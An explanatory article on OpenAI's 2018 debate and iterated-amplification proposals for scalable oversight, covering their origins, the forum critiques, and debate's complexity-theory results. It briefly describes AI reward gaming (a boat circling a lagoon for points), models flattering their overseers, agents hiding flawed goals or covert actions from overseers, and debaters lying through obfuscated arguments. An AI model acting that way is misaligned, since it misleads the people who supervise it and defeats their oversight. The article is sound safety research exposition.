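# OpenAI's 2018 papers on AI debate and iterated amplification: theoretical proposals published under a lab's name

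## What were the two papers, and what problem were they meant to solve?

In 2018 the AI lab OpenAI released two papers on how to train AI systems for tasks that people cannot judge well. *AI safety via debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, proposes iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model, and the model learns to imitate the resulting answers. Each paper presents an idea and argues for it. The experiments are small, and OpenAI called them preliminary at the time.

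The debate paper appeared on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 2 May 2018, and OpenAI announced it on its blog the next day. The amplification paper reached arXiv on 19 October and the blog on 22 October, the same day Irving, Christiano and Amodei posted a revised version of the debate paper. Researchers still work on these proposals. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), produced in collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites both papers.

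### The supervision problem

A machine learning system needs a training signal. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the second paper, Christiano and Amodei describe this as a way to evaluate how well the system is doing so that it can improve. For some tasks, a short program can supply the signal by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. Most real tasks have no such program, so people have to provide the signal, either by doing the task for the model to copy or by judging what the model does.

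An appendix to the amplification paper gives the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The city would like an AI system to work out which design is better, but there is no formula for scoring a transit system. It could train the model to imitate human planners, but their judgments may be far from the best possible ones, and a perfect imitation would repeat every mistake. It could have the model write recommendations and ask the planners to rate them, which only helps if the planners can tell a good recommendation from a bad one that reads well. Or it could train the model on how transit systems actually turn out, but each new piece of data would take ten years to arrive.

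The model may be capable of learning to compare transit designs, but the city lacks a good signal to train it with. A bad signal does damage because the model will optimise for it anyway. Amodei described a case of this to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). OpenAI had trained a system on a boat-racing game that awards points for passing targets. The system found a small lagoon full of targets and kept circling there to collect points, never finishing the race.

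Anyone watching that boat can see that something has gone wrong. The transit case is worse because a model that had learned to please the planners might fill its reports with whatever they find convincing, and the planners, who supply the training signal, would be the least likely to notice.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. Irving (2019) graphed the problem in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides for a talk. As the AI system gets stronger, the reward that a human predicts and the actual reward eventually diverge. He suggested that AI systems should help supervise AI systems to prevent this, and debate and amplification are two ways of doing so. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were thinking along similar lines. Their November 2018 paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*,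 starts from the same observation that tasks like running a business do not come with a reward function.

### The starting point: learning from human preferences

Christiano and Amodei had already made progress on an easier version of the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which they wrote with Leike and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that a system could learn a task from human comparisons alone, without access to the score.

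The system starts by acting more or less at random. Every so often it shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and the person picks the better one. In the video game Pong, the person would prefer a clip in which the system scores a point to one in which it concedes. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward that the system tries to maximise. As the system's behaviour changes, the person compares new clips and the predictor improves. To save the person's time, the researchers trained several predictors and asked about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) highlights this detail in its survey of such methods.

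It worked on Atari games and on simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviours.

The 2017 method addresses a shortage of human attention. When Amodei explained "scalable supervision" to Wiblin that July, he described it as a problem of time, because a person cannot give feedback on every action a system takes. The method lets a system learn from a small amount of feedback, but it doesn't help if that feedback is wrong. Every comparison still depends on a person looking at two clips and seeing which is better. This is easy for Pong but may be impossible for two long transit plans, even if a planner has to answer only one question in a hundred.

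The debate proposal addresses that gap. In OpenAI's blog post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which accompanied the paper, Amodei and Irving say that asking people which behaviours are safe and useful is promising, but that it requires people to recognise good behaviour when they see it. They doubt that people could do this for systems such as one working in computer security or one coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

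### The two proposals

In debate, the city would have two AI agents argue over its question. One agent says that the first design is better because it costs less. The other replies that the cost estimate leaves out maintenance. The first agent answers that maintenance is in the estimate, and now they disagree about something a planner can look up. At the end of this short exchange, the planner decides which agent gave the more true and useful information, without having to understand either design as a whole. Her verdict is used to train both agents. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent trying to expose it, so agents trained this way for long enough end up telling the truth.

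In iterated amplification, the planner does more herself. She splits the question into smaller ones (decomposition), such as which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model answer these, and she combines their answers into an overall judgment that should be better than the model could have produced alone. The model then trains to reach that judgment directly, without her help. Its copies are now slightly more capable, so she can use them on a harder question, and the process repeats. The smallest questions are simple enough for a person to answer unaided.

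Both proposals assume that a judgment too large for a person can be broken into pieces that a person can get right. This seems plausible for much of the transit problem, since a planner can check one line of a budget. It is less clear what happens when people disagree over values, such as whether a cheaper system is worth more disruption to the people who live along the route. The amplification paper's breakdown of the transit example includes choices of this kind, and its authors hoped that the model would learn them along the way. In the May post, Amodei and Irving acknowledged the equivalent risk for debate. They wrote that people might be poor judges, either because even the simplest disputed facts are beyond them or because they believe what they want to believe, and they asked for tests on value-laden questions.

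"AI safety via debate" presents debate only as a way to get a training signal for complicated goals. According to the paper, debate does not guarantee that a system will keep behaving well in unfamiliar conditions, which requires other techniques.

### OpenAI in 2018

When these papers appeared, OpenAI was a non-profit funded by donations, very different from the organisation it is today. Two weeks before the debate paper, Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, described it to a committee of the US Congress as a non-profit research company whose goal was to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show revenue of just under $50 million for 2018, 99.9% of it from contributions, and slightly higher expenses. A copy of the same year's return in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* lists 113 employees and a mission "unconstrained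 by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI (2019) announced the move to a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, after both papers, and said even then that it was working only on new technology, not on commercial products.

Safety was a small part of OpenAI's work. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI had about 55 people and that the safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. In May 2018 someone who shared the debate paper on a web forum introduced Irving, Christiano and Amodei as "the OpenAI safety team". The team grew, and by April 2019 Irving was showing a chart with four safety subteams. But Clark had told Congress that much of OpenAI's research went into advancing AI capabilities, and the summary of technical accomplishments in OpenAI's 2018 tax return covers only a robot hand and a system that plays the video game Dota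 2, with no mention of debate or amplification.

Amodei said in the 2017 interview that most of his colleagues at OpenAI thought the safety issues were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on them yet. Although the proposals carried OpenAI's name, the lab mainly did other research, and the debate paper was the work of most or all of the safety team.

Two of the authors, Irving and Christiano, have continued to work on AI safety. Irving had moved to Google DeepMind by 2023, when he and his co-authors tried to repair a weakness in the original debate proposal in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls the company, and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined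 the foundation's board in September 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026).

### Preprints, and the trouble with grading an idea

Both papers are preprints, which the authors posted publicly on arXiv before any peer review. In peer review, a conference or journal asks other researchers in the field to look for mistakes and recommend whether to accept a paper. ArXiv only screens submissions lightly. Preprints can be excellent, and machine-learning researchers read and cite them all the time, but a paper's presence on arXiv is almost no evidence that independent experts found it convincing. The 2017 preferences paper did go through peer review, and appeared at the field's main conference, now called NeurIPS.

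A typical machine learning paper presents a method, runs it on a task that others have tried, and reports how it compares. A reviewer could easily approach the earlier preferences paper this way, because it reported Atari scores and hours of human effort. The debate paper might be called a mostly conceptual proposal, since its main contribution is the idea and the case for it. In the OpenAI post, Amodei and Irving told readers that most of the paper analyses debate as a concept.

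Amodei wanted safety researchers to work on problems they could test straight away. He talked to Wiblin about a "magic of empiricism", meaning that long chains of reasoning drift away from reality unless something checks them against it. He had also seen a drawback to this approach when, after the 2017 paper, some colleagues told him that the work was ordinary machine learning and that they could not see what it had to do with the far more powerful systems he was worried about.

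Debate and amplification are meant for the tasks on which it is hardest to tell whether they work. More effort on the experiments would not have removed this deeper difficulty. If somebody has a reliable answer key for transit designs, the city can train its model on the key and needs neither method. If nobody has one, nobody can measure how often the method picks the better design.

Researchers can get round this by taking a task with known answers and hiding them from part of the system. In the debate experiment, the debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit and the judge saw only a few pixels, so the debaters' extra knowledge stood in for extra ability. For amplification, the researchers chose five algorithmic puzzles and, in the words of the OpenAI post, pretended not to know the direct solutions. They also had not yet used a real person in the human's role. Christiano and Amodei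 wrote that tasks truly beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype. These are toy experiments, small tests in an artificial setting that can show that a method runs. A good result on the puzzles is some evidence for the idea, but concluding that it would work for the transit system requires a further argument, which a sceptic could reject.

Christiano had been developing these ideas in public, largely on his own blog, before OpenAI published them. The papers added a well-known lab's name and results from small experiments. Did machine-learning researchers take the proposals more seriously because of the name? Did the experiments persuade anybody, or would the papers have been received the same way without them?

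## Where did the ideas come from before OpenAI published them?

Christiano worked out the central idea of the amplification paper in a series of blog posts that began in December 2014, almost four years before OpenAI released the paper. Readers on AI safety forums argued with him about the idea. Debate has a shorter history, because Irving arrived at it while thinking about amplification.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

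People who worried about powerful AI mostly imagined a system pursuing a goal, and asked how to give it the right one. Christiano's December 2014 post proposed an alternative, the approval-directed agent. Before acting, this agent estimates how highly the person it works for would rate each option if they considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

This differs from pursuing Hugh's goals. If Arthur plays chess this way, it makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepted this drawback because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh gets bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the problem, since Hugh would change the goal if he found out.

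Hugh's ratings still need to reflect how much worse some actions are than others. Christiano imagined Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur will drive across because that is very likely to be the best action, even though a collapse would be much worse than a detour.

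A bigger limitation is that Arthur can't be much better than Hugh at judging what to do. Christiano answers this in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*. If a weak agent thinks for a long time, it can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. The new agent can then oversee one slightly smarter still, and so on, until the limit is the available technology rather than the overseer. Amplification is a more detailed version of this idea.

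### HCH and ALBA

In January 2016 Christiano defined an ideal for this kind of process and called it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, Hugh has a question and a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end.

In the transit example, the planner might ask one copy of herself which design would cost less. That copy might ask another what it costs to maintain a kilometre of track, and combine the reply with several others. Any number of copies can contribute, and none does more work than one person could manage. Christiano thought this was the best way he had to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

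Nobody can build HCH, because it requires perfect imitations of a person. Christiano also described a version that a computer could run, in which a prediction algorithm guesses what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. This version can't be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and he suspected it would be less capable. He also thought that the more guarded the person is, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to reflect that person's interests.

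HCH describes a target but not how to train anything to reach it. ALBA, from February 2016, is a training procedure that alternates between two steps. First, a person trains an agent to choose whatever action the person would currently rate most highly. The agent ends up no better than the person at anything except speed. Then the person uses the fast agent to build a slow process that makes better decisions, for example by giving parts of a problem to different copies of the agent. The slow process takes the person's place in training the next fast agent, and the two steps repeat.

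An ALBA agent learns to get a good rating for its next action rather than to maximize reward over time. Any foresight therefore has to come from the overseer, who must consider long-term consequences when rating. The forum post *ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems* illustrates how demanding this is with a robot that could store a photo from its sensors for a later task. To rate that action, the overseer has to know which information will be worth having later.

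The overseer also has to know what the agent is doing. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in March 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), gave an example of what an overseer could miss. If an AI system writes a program to solve Rubik's Cubes, anyone can run the program and see whether it solves them, but that won't reveal whether the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Christiano hoped to handle such cases by using an overseer smarter than the agent and giving it some access to the agent's reasoning, perhaps through a second model that shares the agent's internal parameters and generates explanations.

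### Amplification becomes a problem of its own

In October 2016 Christiano separated ALBA's amplifying step, capability amplification, from its training step. He defined capability amplification as using a policy A to build a better policy, A⁺, where a policy is any rule that turns inputs into outputs. The builder can use as many copies of A as necessary and can be very wasteful. In Christiano's version, A runs in one second, while A⁺ may take a day.

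His example was whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A can't answer this alone, but a person can answer it by asking A how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person can then reply that sugar is about six times more soluble.

How far can this go if you repeat it? Christiano defined a policy C as reachable from A if there is a chain of policies

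A = B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ = C, with Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁ at every step,

where ⪰ means "at least as good as" and every policy in the chain has to be one that a computer can run efficiently. Each policy is therefore no better than the amplified version of the one before it. This matches the loop in ALBA, where a slow process has to become a fast agent again before the next round. Ideally, every efficient policy would be reachable from a policy that does nothing at all, with a person doing the first round of work from scratch.

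If some policies aren't reachable, there must be an obstruction, a way of dividing the policies into a lower and an upper group so that amplification never leads from the lower group to the upper one. In a simple example Christiano constructed, a person's brain stores an answer for every string of ones and zeros, and the only way to look up an answer is to read the string to the person at one digit per second. If the procedure lasts N seconds, the system can't look up the answer to a string of N+1 digits, however many copies it uses. This is harmless if the stored answers are random, but if they hold something useful, like the person's skill at making predictions, the system may lose to a competitor that learned the skill another way.

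Christiano also gave a more realistic example, in which the system must write a very good textbook on general relativity, but the person inside it has never encountered calculus and lasts only a day. Perhaps no copy of that person could understand general relativity before the day ended. The understanding would have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write correct sentences together. He wrote that this sounded like a hard problem.

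He also thought capability amplification was less tractable than his other research problems and unlikely to be a good direction for machine learning researchers. He recommended it to people with a philosophical focus. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, supported the research with a grant. Two years later, OpenAI published a machine learning paper on amplification.

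The version closest to that paper came from somebody else. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*, an index of forum posts, lists Ajeya Cotra as the author of "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which she wrote as a guest post for Christiano and which was in circulation by March 2018. Cotra explained the scheme by comparing it to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests promising moves, and a search procedure uses the suggestions to look ahead and settle on better ones. The network then trains to predict what the search would choose, which makes the next search stronger. Cotra put a person with many AI assistants in place of the search. Her summary of the whole method was a single line to repeat:

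A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

H is the person and A is the model. Amplify combines the person with many copies of the model, and Distill trains a new model to do the same work faster.

Cotra acknowledged that the scheme relied on capabilities nobody had yet and would work only under three conditions: distilling had to preserve the person's values, amplifying had to avoid introducing harmful aims, and at least some people had to be able to keep getting better results indefinitely by adding assistants and time. A nonprofit called Ought was gathering evidence on the second and third conditions.

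Yudkowsky pointed out that Go differs from most other tasks because its rules determine who won, so AlphaGo Zero's training always has an outside check. He imagined a Go network without such a check, which could learn only from its own longer deliberations and would get no better than those deliberations could make it. Christiano agreed that amplification can't beat letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't see this as a strong objection because he expected people given that much time to reach good enough answers eventually.

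### Objections on the forums

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, thought that ALBA was good in practice but confused in principle. He asked readers to imagine a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. A person gives it to a weak agent, which passes it unchanged to a stronger one, and so on. Eventually one of the agents is powerful enough to push the world into very strange circumstances, where the reward function no longer matches human happiness, and the results are disastrous. Armstrong concluded that it makes no sense to call an agent "aligned" without saying how capable it is.

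Christiano replied that by "aligned" he meant something like "trying its best to do what we want". He said an agent would be failing at this if it gave its successor a goal that would clearly take control away from people, whatever reward function the agent had inherited. He added that he didn't know what Armstrong really wanted even in everyday situations, but could still try to help him get it.

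I think this answers the objection as Armstrong first put it, because an agent that is trying to help can refuse to pass on a bad goal. The difficulty then becomes training an agent that is really trying to help, and Christiano admitted that a trained system might generalise catastrophically to situations it had never seen. Armstrong said this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano saw it as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, which researchers could study separately from ALBA, but Armstrong disagreed. Christiano did say his abstractions were a likely place for the whole approach to break down.

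The 2017 forum post *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* is a more sympathetic critique. Its author liked that Christiano was "going for the throat" by trying to solve the entire problem, but couldn't see how to make further theoretical progress on ALBA. Proving that amplification works would require a mathematical model of people as reasoners with limited computing power, under which something like HCH succeeds. No such model existed, and showing that real people fit it would be a separate challenge. Without a proof, ALBA rested on a series of individually plausible claims, and the author had come to think that such claims are very hard to act on because they don't usually come with a detailed reason to expect that they are true.

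Christiano agreed that he wouldn't have a formal proof of amplification. He wanted an argument based on plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for them. This is a reasonable standard, and most engineering meets no higher one. But the case for amplification therefore depended on evidence that did not exist in 2017.

A long exchange followed about whether anyone could trust a reasoning process they didn't fully understand. Christiano compared it to using a toaster. He could watch an engineer build one, check that it toasts, and use it without any theory of how engineers think. He specified that the engineer was less capable than him in every respect, so he would catch anything tricky. In amplification the overseer is supposed to have the same advantage over the agent it trains, and the comparison is reassuring only if amplification preserves that advantage.

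### The Hessian-free challenge

Yudkowsky wrote his critique on 16 March 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018), which he co-founded, posted it on 19 May, seventeen days after the debate paper became public, with Christiano's answers between the paragraphs.

Much of the critique is about imitation. Yudkowsky argued that imitating a great Go player so well that a scholar can't tell the difference is harder than beating that player. By the same reasoning, an AI system that could imitate a person exactly would already be dangerously capable, and an inexact imitation might lose whatever made the person trustworthy. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic. He was relying on informed oversight and on techniques to keep systems from failing badly in rare situations. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced" he was doomed if either was impossible.

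In his most concrete challenge, Yudkowsky asked how any number of copies of an agent, each running for one day, could invent Hessian-free optimization. This technique trains neural networks using information about the curvature of the error, without writing out the full table of second derivatives. Each copy starts with concrete arithmetic and is smart enough to understand algebra by evening. Yudkowsky chose the technique because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let somebody without calculus use the idea in an engineering design.

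The only way Yudkowsky could see for the agents to succeed was to carry out the steps of a larger calculation that none of them understood. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a person who produces Chinese replies by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a person couldn't use the system to order the food they like. In the same way, the agents' good intentions wouldn't control what the larger calculation did.

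On safety, Christiano replied that he had never assumed that good parts make a good whole. He thought systems become misaligned because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing the problem, and repeat. He agreed that if the combined system started optimising for something else, they would be "back to square one".

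Somebody has to check for this, and if no agent understands the calculation, it isn't obvious who can. In the comments below the post, a defender of the proposal suggested dividing up the checking as well, and argued that it would be easier than the original problem. That may be right, but it assumes that people can split a hard piece of understanding into parts, which Yudkowsky doubted.

Christiano suggested running an experiment to see whether the agents could do it at all. The literal experiment would have required machine learning to invent new algorithms, which was far beyond it in 2018, so he wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. Their exchange doesn't settle on one. Christiano and colleagues didn't run such a test in the October paper either, since nobody in their experiments had to work with a concept too large for one person.

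Yudkowsky's challenge is also very close to the general relativity textbook problem, which Christiano had published seventeen months earlier. Christiano's replies in 2018 contain no method for solving it. So I think Yudkowsky won this exchange, though Christiano had already identified the problem he raised.

The commenters narrowed the disagreement further. One sceptic was willing to believe that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that a trillion scientists could do it in ten minutes each. Each scientist might need a day or two to catch up on what the others had found, which leaves most of a week for new work but can't be done in ten minutes. If this is right, adding more copies won't make up for giving each one too little time to think.

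A supporter predicted that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations of people breaking such tasks into tiny pieces. When a reader asked about this two years later, the supporter said that the demonstrations had not appeared and that progress had been much slower than hoped. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's side, though a missed deadline doesn't show that the tasks can't be broken up this way.

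Yudkowsky ended by saying that the scheme didn't work in its present state, and that people should give Christiano as much money as he could use.

### How amplification led to debate

In OpenAI's debate paper, Irving, Christiano and Amodei write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Irving gave more detail on a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*. He had been thinking about amplification and discussing it with Christiano, and had two worries.

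Amplification relies on a person to ask all the right subquestions. Irving imagined a group of people assessing a job candidate. None of them wants to be racist, but the candidate's name influences their answers at every step, and nobody thinks to ask about it. An amplified version of this group could answer thousands of subquestions and still make the same mistake.

He also worried that if breaking questions down made training much slower, people would use faster, less safe methods instead. DeepMind's AlphaGo changed his mind. He believed that it searched through possible moves during training as well as in play, though this is actually true of its successor, AlphaGo Zero, and he thought the search was a large part of why training worked so well. This suggested to him that careful deliberation might not put a system at a disadvantage.

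AlphaGo also helped Irving with a problem he had been stuck on. If an AI system gives an answer that people can't judge, you could train a second module to explain it. But the explanation might be hard to judge too, so you would need a third module to explain the explanation, and so on. To Irving this looked like "ridiculous epicycles". Then he realised that the second module could look for flaws in the answer, and the third could look for flaws in the second's criticism. Each module then works against the one before it, which makes the whole stack a two-player game that one side wins and the other loses. Machine learning had just proved very good at games of this kind.

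The debate paper explicitly connects debate to amplification, which it describes as training one module to answer questions, another to produce subquestions, and a third to combine the results. In debate, the answering module becomes a debater, the subquestion module becomes the opposing debater, and the combining module becomes the judge. The opposing debater learns by trying to win instead of learning from subquestions that people wrote. This lets debate handle the job candidate example, because an agent can win by pointing out the bias that nobody in the room had noticed.

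Debate can also take far fewer steps than amplification. Suppose someone wants the best of a thousand holiday destinations and can only compare two at a time. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament, with about ten rounds. In debate, one agent names a destination and the other tries to name a better one. This single exchange finds the best destination if both agents play perfectly and the person can rank any pair correctly. "AI Safety via Debate" notes that amplification could gain the same advantage by training its questioner as an adversary, which makes the two methods more similar than they first appear.

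Debate doesn't remove the relativity textbook problem. An opponent can find the exact step where an argument goes wrong, but the judge still has to recognize the error. Irving and his co-authors included this among their reasons for pessimism, writing that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand.

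## How is AI debate supposed to work, and what did the handwritten-digit experiment show?

Debate is a game between two AI agents, and OpenAI's paper defines it in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer. The answers can be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

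A human judge gets instructions in plain English, such as to reward the agent who said "the most useful true thing". The agents choose their own answers, so both can choose the true one, whereas a lawyer or a student in a debating contest has a side to argue for.

The two agents can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself. This keeps them evenly matched, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. As in the 2017 work on human preferences, another model learns to predict people's verdicts and judges in their place. Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumed that judging is easier than debating, so this model could be weaker than the debaters. Irving was less sure on the 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast. If the judge model has to reach human level before the debaters can learn from it, somebody must first train a trustworthy human-level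 model without the help of debate.

After training, a user can skip the debate and take the agent's first move as its answer, because the agent has learned to give answers that would survive a debate. This also works for answers that are too long to check. Irving imagined two agents each writing a 300-page book and then debating which is better. If one hides a malicious argument in the middle of its book, the other can win by pointing to that page, so the best opening move is to write a good book.

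### The central claim

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI safety via debate" presents this as an empirical claim, which could be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

If it is true, they also hope that both agents tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own. They hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the agents who reach it are about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures.

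### One line of argument in place of a whole tree

Suppose a judge asks two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

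The game ends when an agent gives up, however confident the judge feels, because she may feel certain too soon. After Bob's first move, for example, she might think Bali is obviously right because she has forgotten about the passport.

Alice and Bob leave out almost everything relevant to the question, such as Bali's beaches and what Alaska is like in summer. Each possible reply leads to others, so the possible arguments form an enormous tree, and the judge sees only one path through it. But Alice chose the passport because it was her best reply, so if she loses, she would probably have lost with any other reply too. Similarly, one game of Go between two strong players is evidence about which opening move was better, although they never play out the alternatives.

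Debate requires strict rules. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Alaska wasn't the best choice. An agent also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win, whereas a team in a competitive debate has to answer all of them. "AI safety via debate" says human judges might find this rule unnatural. A judge who has watched Alice refute Bob's weaker point may still believe his more moving one.

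Debate also requires strong players. Irving gave the example of a debater who says that there are no black swans. If exactly one exists, the other debater can win by pointing to it, but only after finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees the same debate she would see if there were no black swans. Later researchers found a harder version of this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in which a liar builds an argument so large that an honest opponent can't locate the mistake.

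### What a limited judge can decide

"AI Safety via Debate" makes the idea precise using complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The paper replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that takes a question q and anything the debaters have said, and outputs yes or no. H has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

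| What the judge sees | When the answer is "yes" | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One agent's evidence | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A debate of polynomial length | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check in a reasonable time. A large sudoku puzzle may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. In the transit example, training a model to imitate the planners is like P, since the model learns to do only what they can already do. Asking the planners to rate the model's recommendations is like NP, since they can approve a plan they couldn't have written, as long as they can tell it is good.

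The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". Alice wants the judge to say yes, and Bob wants the judge to say no. The formula in the third row means that Alice has some statement x that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another symbol, alternating between ∃ for Alice's choices and ∀ for Bob's. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes extremely long. PSPACE contains every problem in P, and most researchers expect it to be far larger. Quanta Magazine (2025) calls the relationship between the two classes one of the central questions of complexity theory.

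The paper's theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The published proof is two sentences long and relies on a textbook result, but the idea is simple. Suppose a program uses m bits of memory. It may run for as many as 2ᵐ steps, which is too many for the judge to follow, but a snapshot of its memory at any moment is only m bits long. Alice claims that the program ends with "yes". She has to give a snapshot from halfway through the run. If her claim is false, at least one of the two halves must contain an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then gives a snapshot from the middle of that half, and so on. After about m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

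Conversely, a computer with a polynomial amount of memory can work out who wins any such debate by trying one line of play at a time and reusing the memory. So debates of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

Mathematicians had long known most of this. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, studied two powerful players who argue in front of a limited judge. They imagined a voter too busy to hear more than a few sound bites from two candidates. If the candidates use the right format, the voter can check a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the debate and still identify the winner with high probability, for every problem in PSPACE. The debate paper doesn't cite their work. OpenAI's researchers added the proposal to train AI systems this way.

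### Counting primes by debate

The paper's best worked example is counting the prime numbers below some limit. There are six below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's split | True split | Bob picks |
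|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have picked whichever half contained it. If she had said six and told the truth at every step, Bob would have had no false claim to pick.

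The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number for primality. Debate's advantage over direct counting grows with the limit. To count the primes among the roughly 10³⁰ numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, a debate takes 100 rounds and still ends with a single check. The fastest counting method cited in the paper would take around 10¹⁵ steps.

Bob has the hard job, because he must know the true count for every range to pick the false half. The theorem assumes that he has unlimited computing power and that the judge is perfectly reliable, whereas real debaters have limited computing power and real judges make mistakes.

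The theorem also lets you choose a judge to suit the problem, while a human judge has only the judgment they already have. Irving and his co-authors took the theorem to mean that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited only by the debaters, and said the question is whether people are above that threshold. They called the complexity results "analogies only" and didn't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The results do support the idea that a weak judge need not severely limit what debaters can learn.

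Theorists have kept extending this work. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adding cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit with a billion logic gates can compute the answer, its formula gives a limit of about 33 bits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and looks for protocols that consult it as rarely as possible. These results add much to the theory of debate, but they don't show whether people judge well enough.

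### The handwritten-digit experiment

"AI Safety via Debate" proposes that agents debate in ordinary language, but the language models of 2018 weren't good enough, so the experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only a few pixels.

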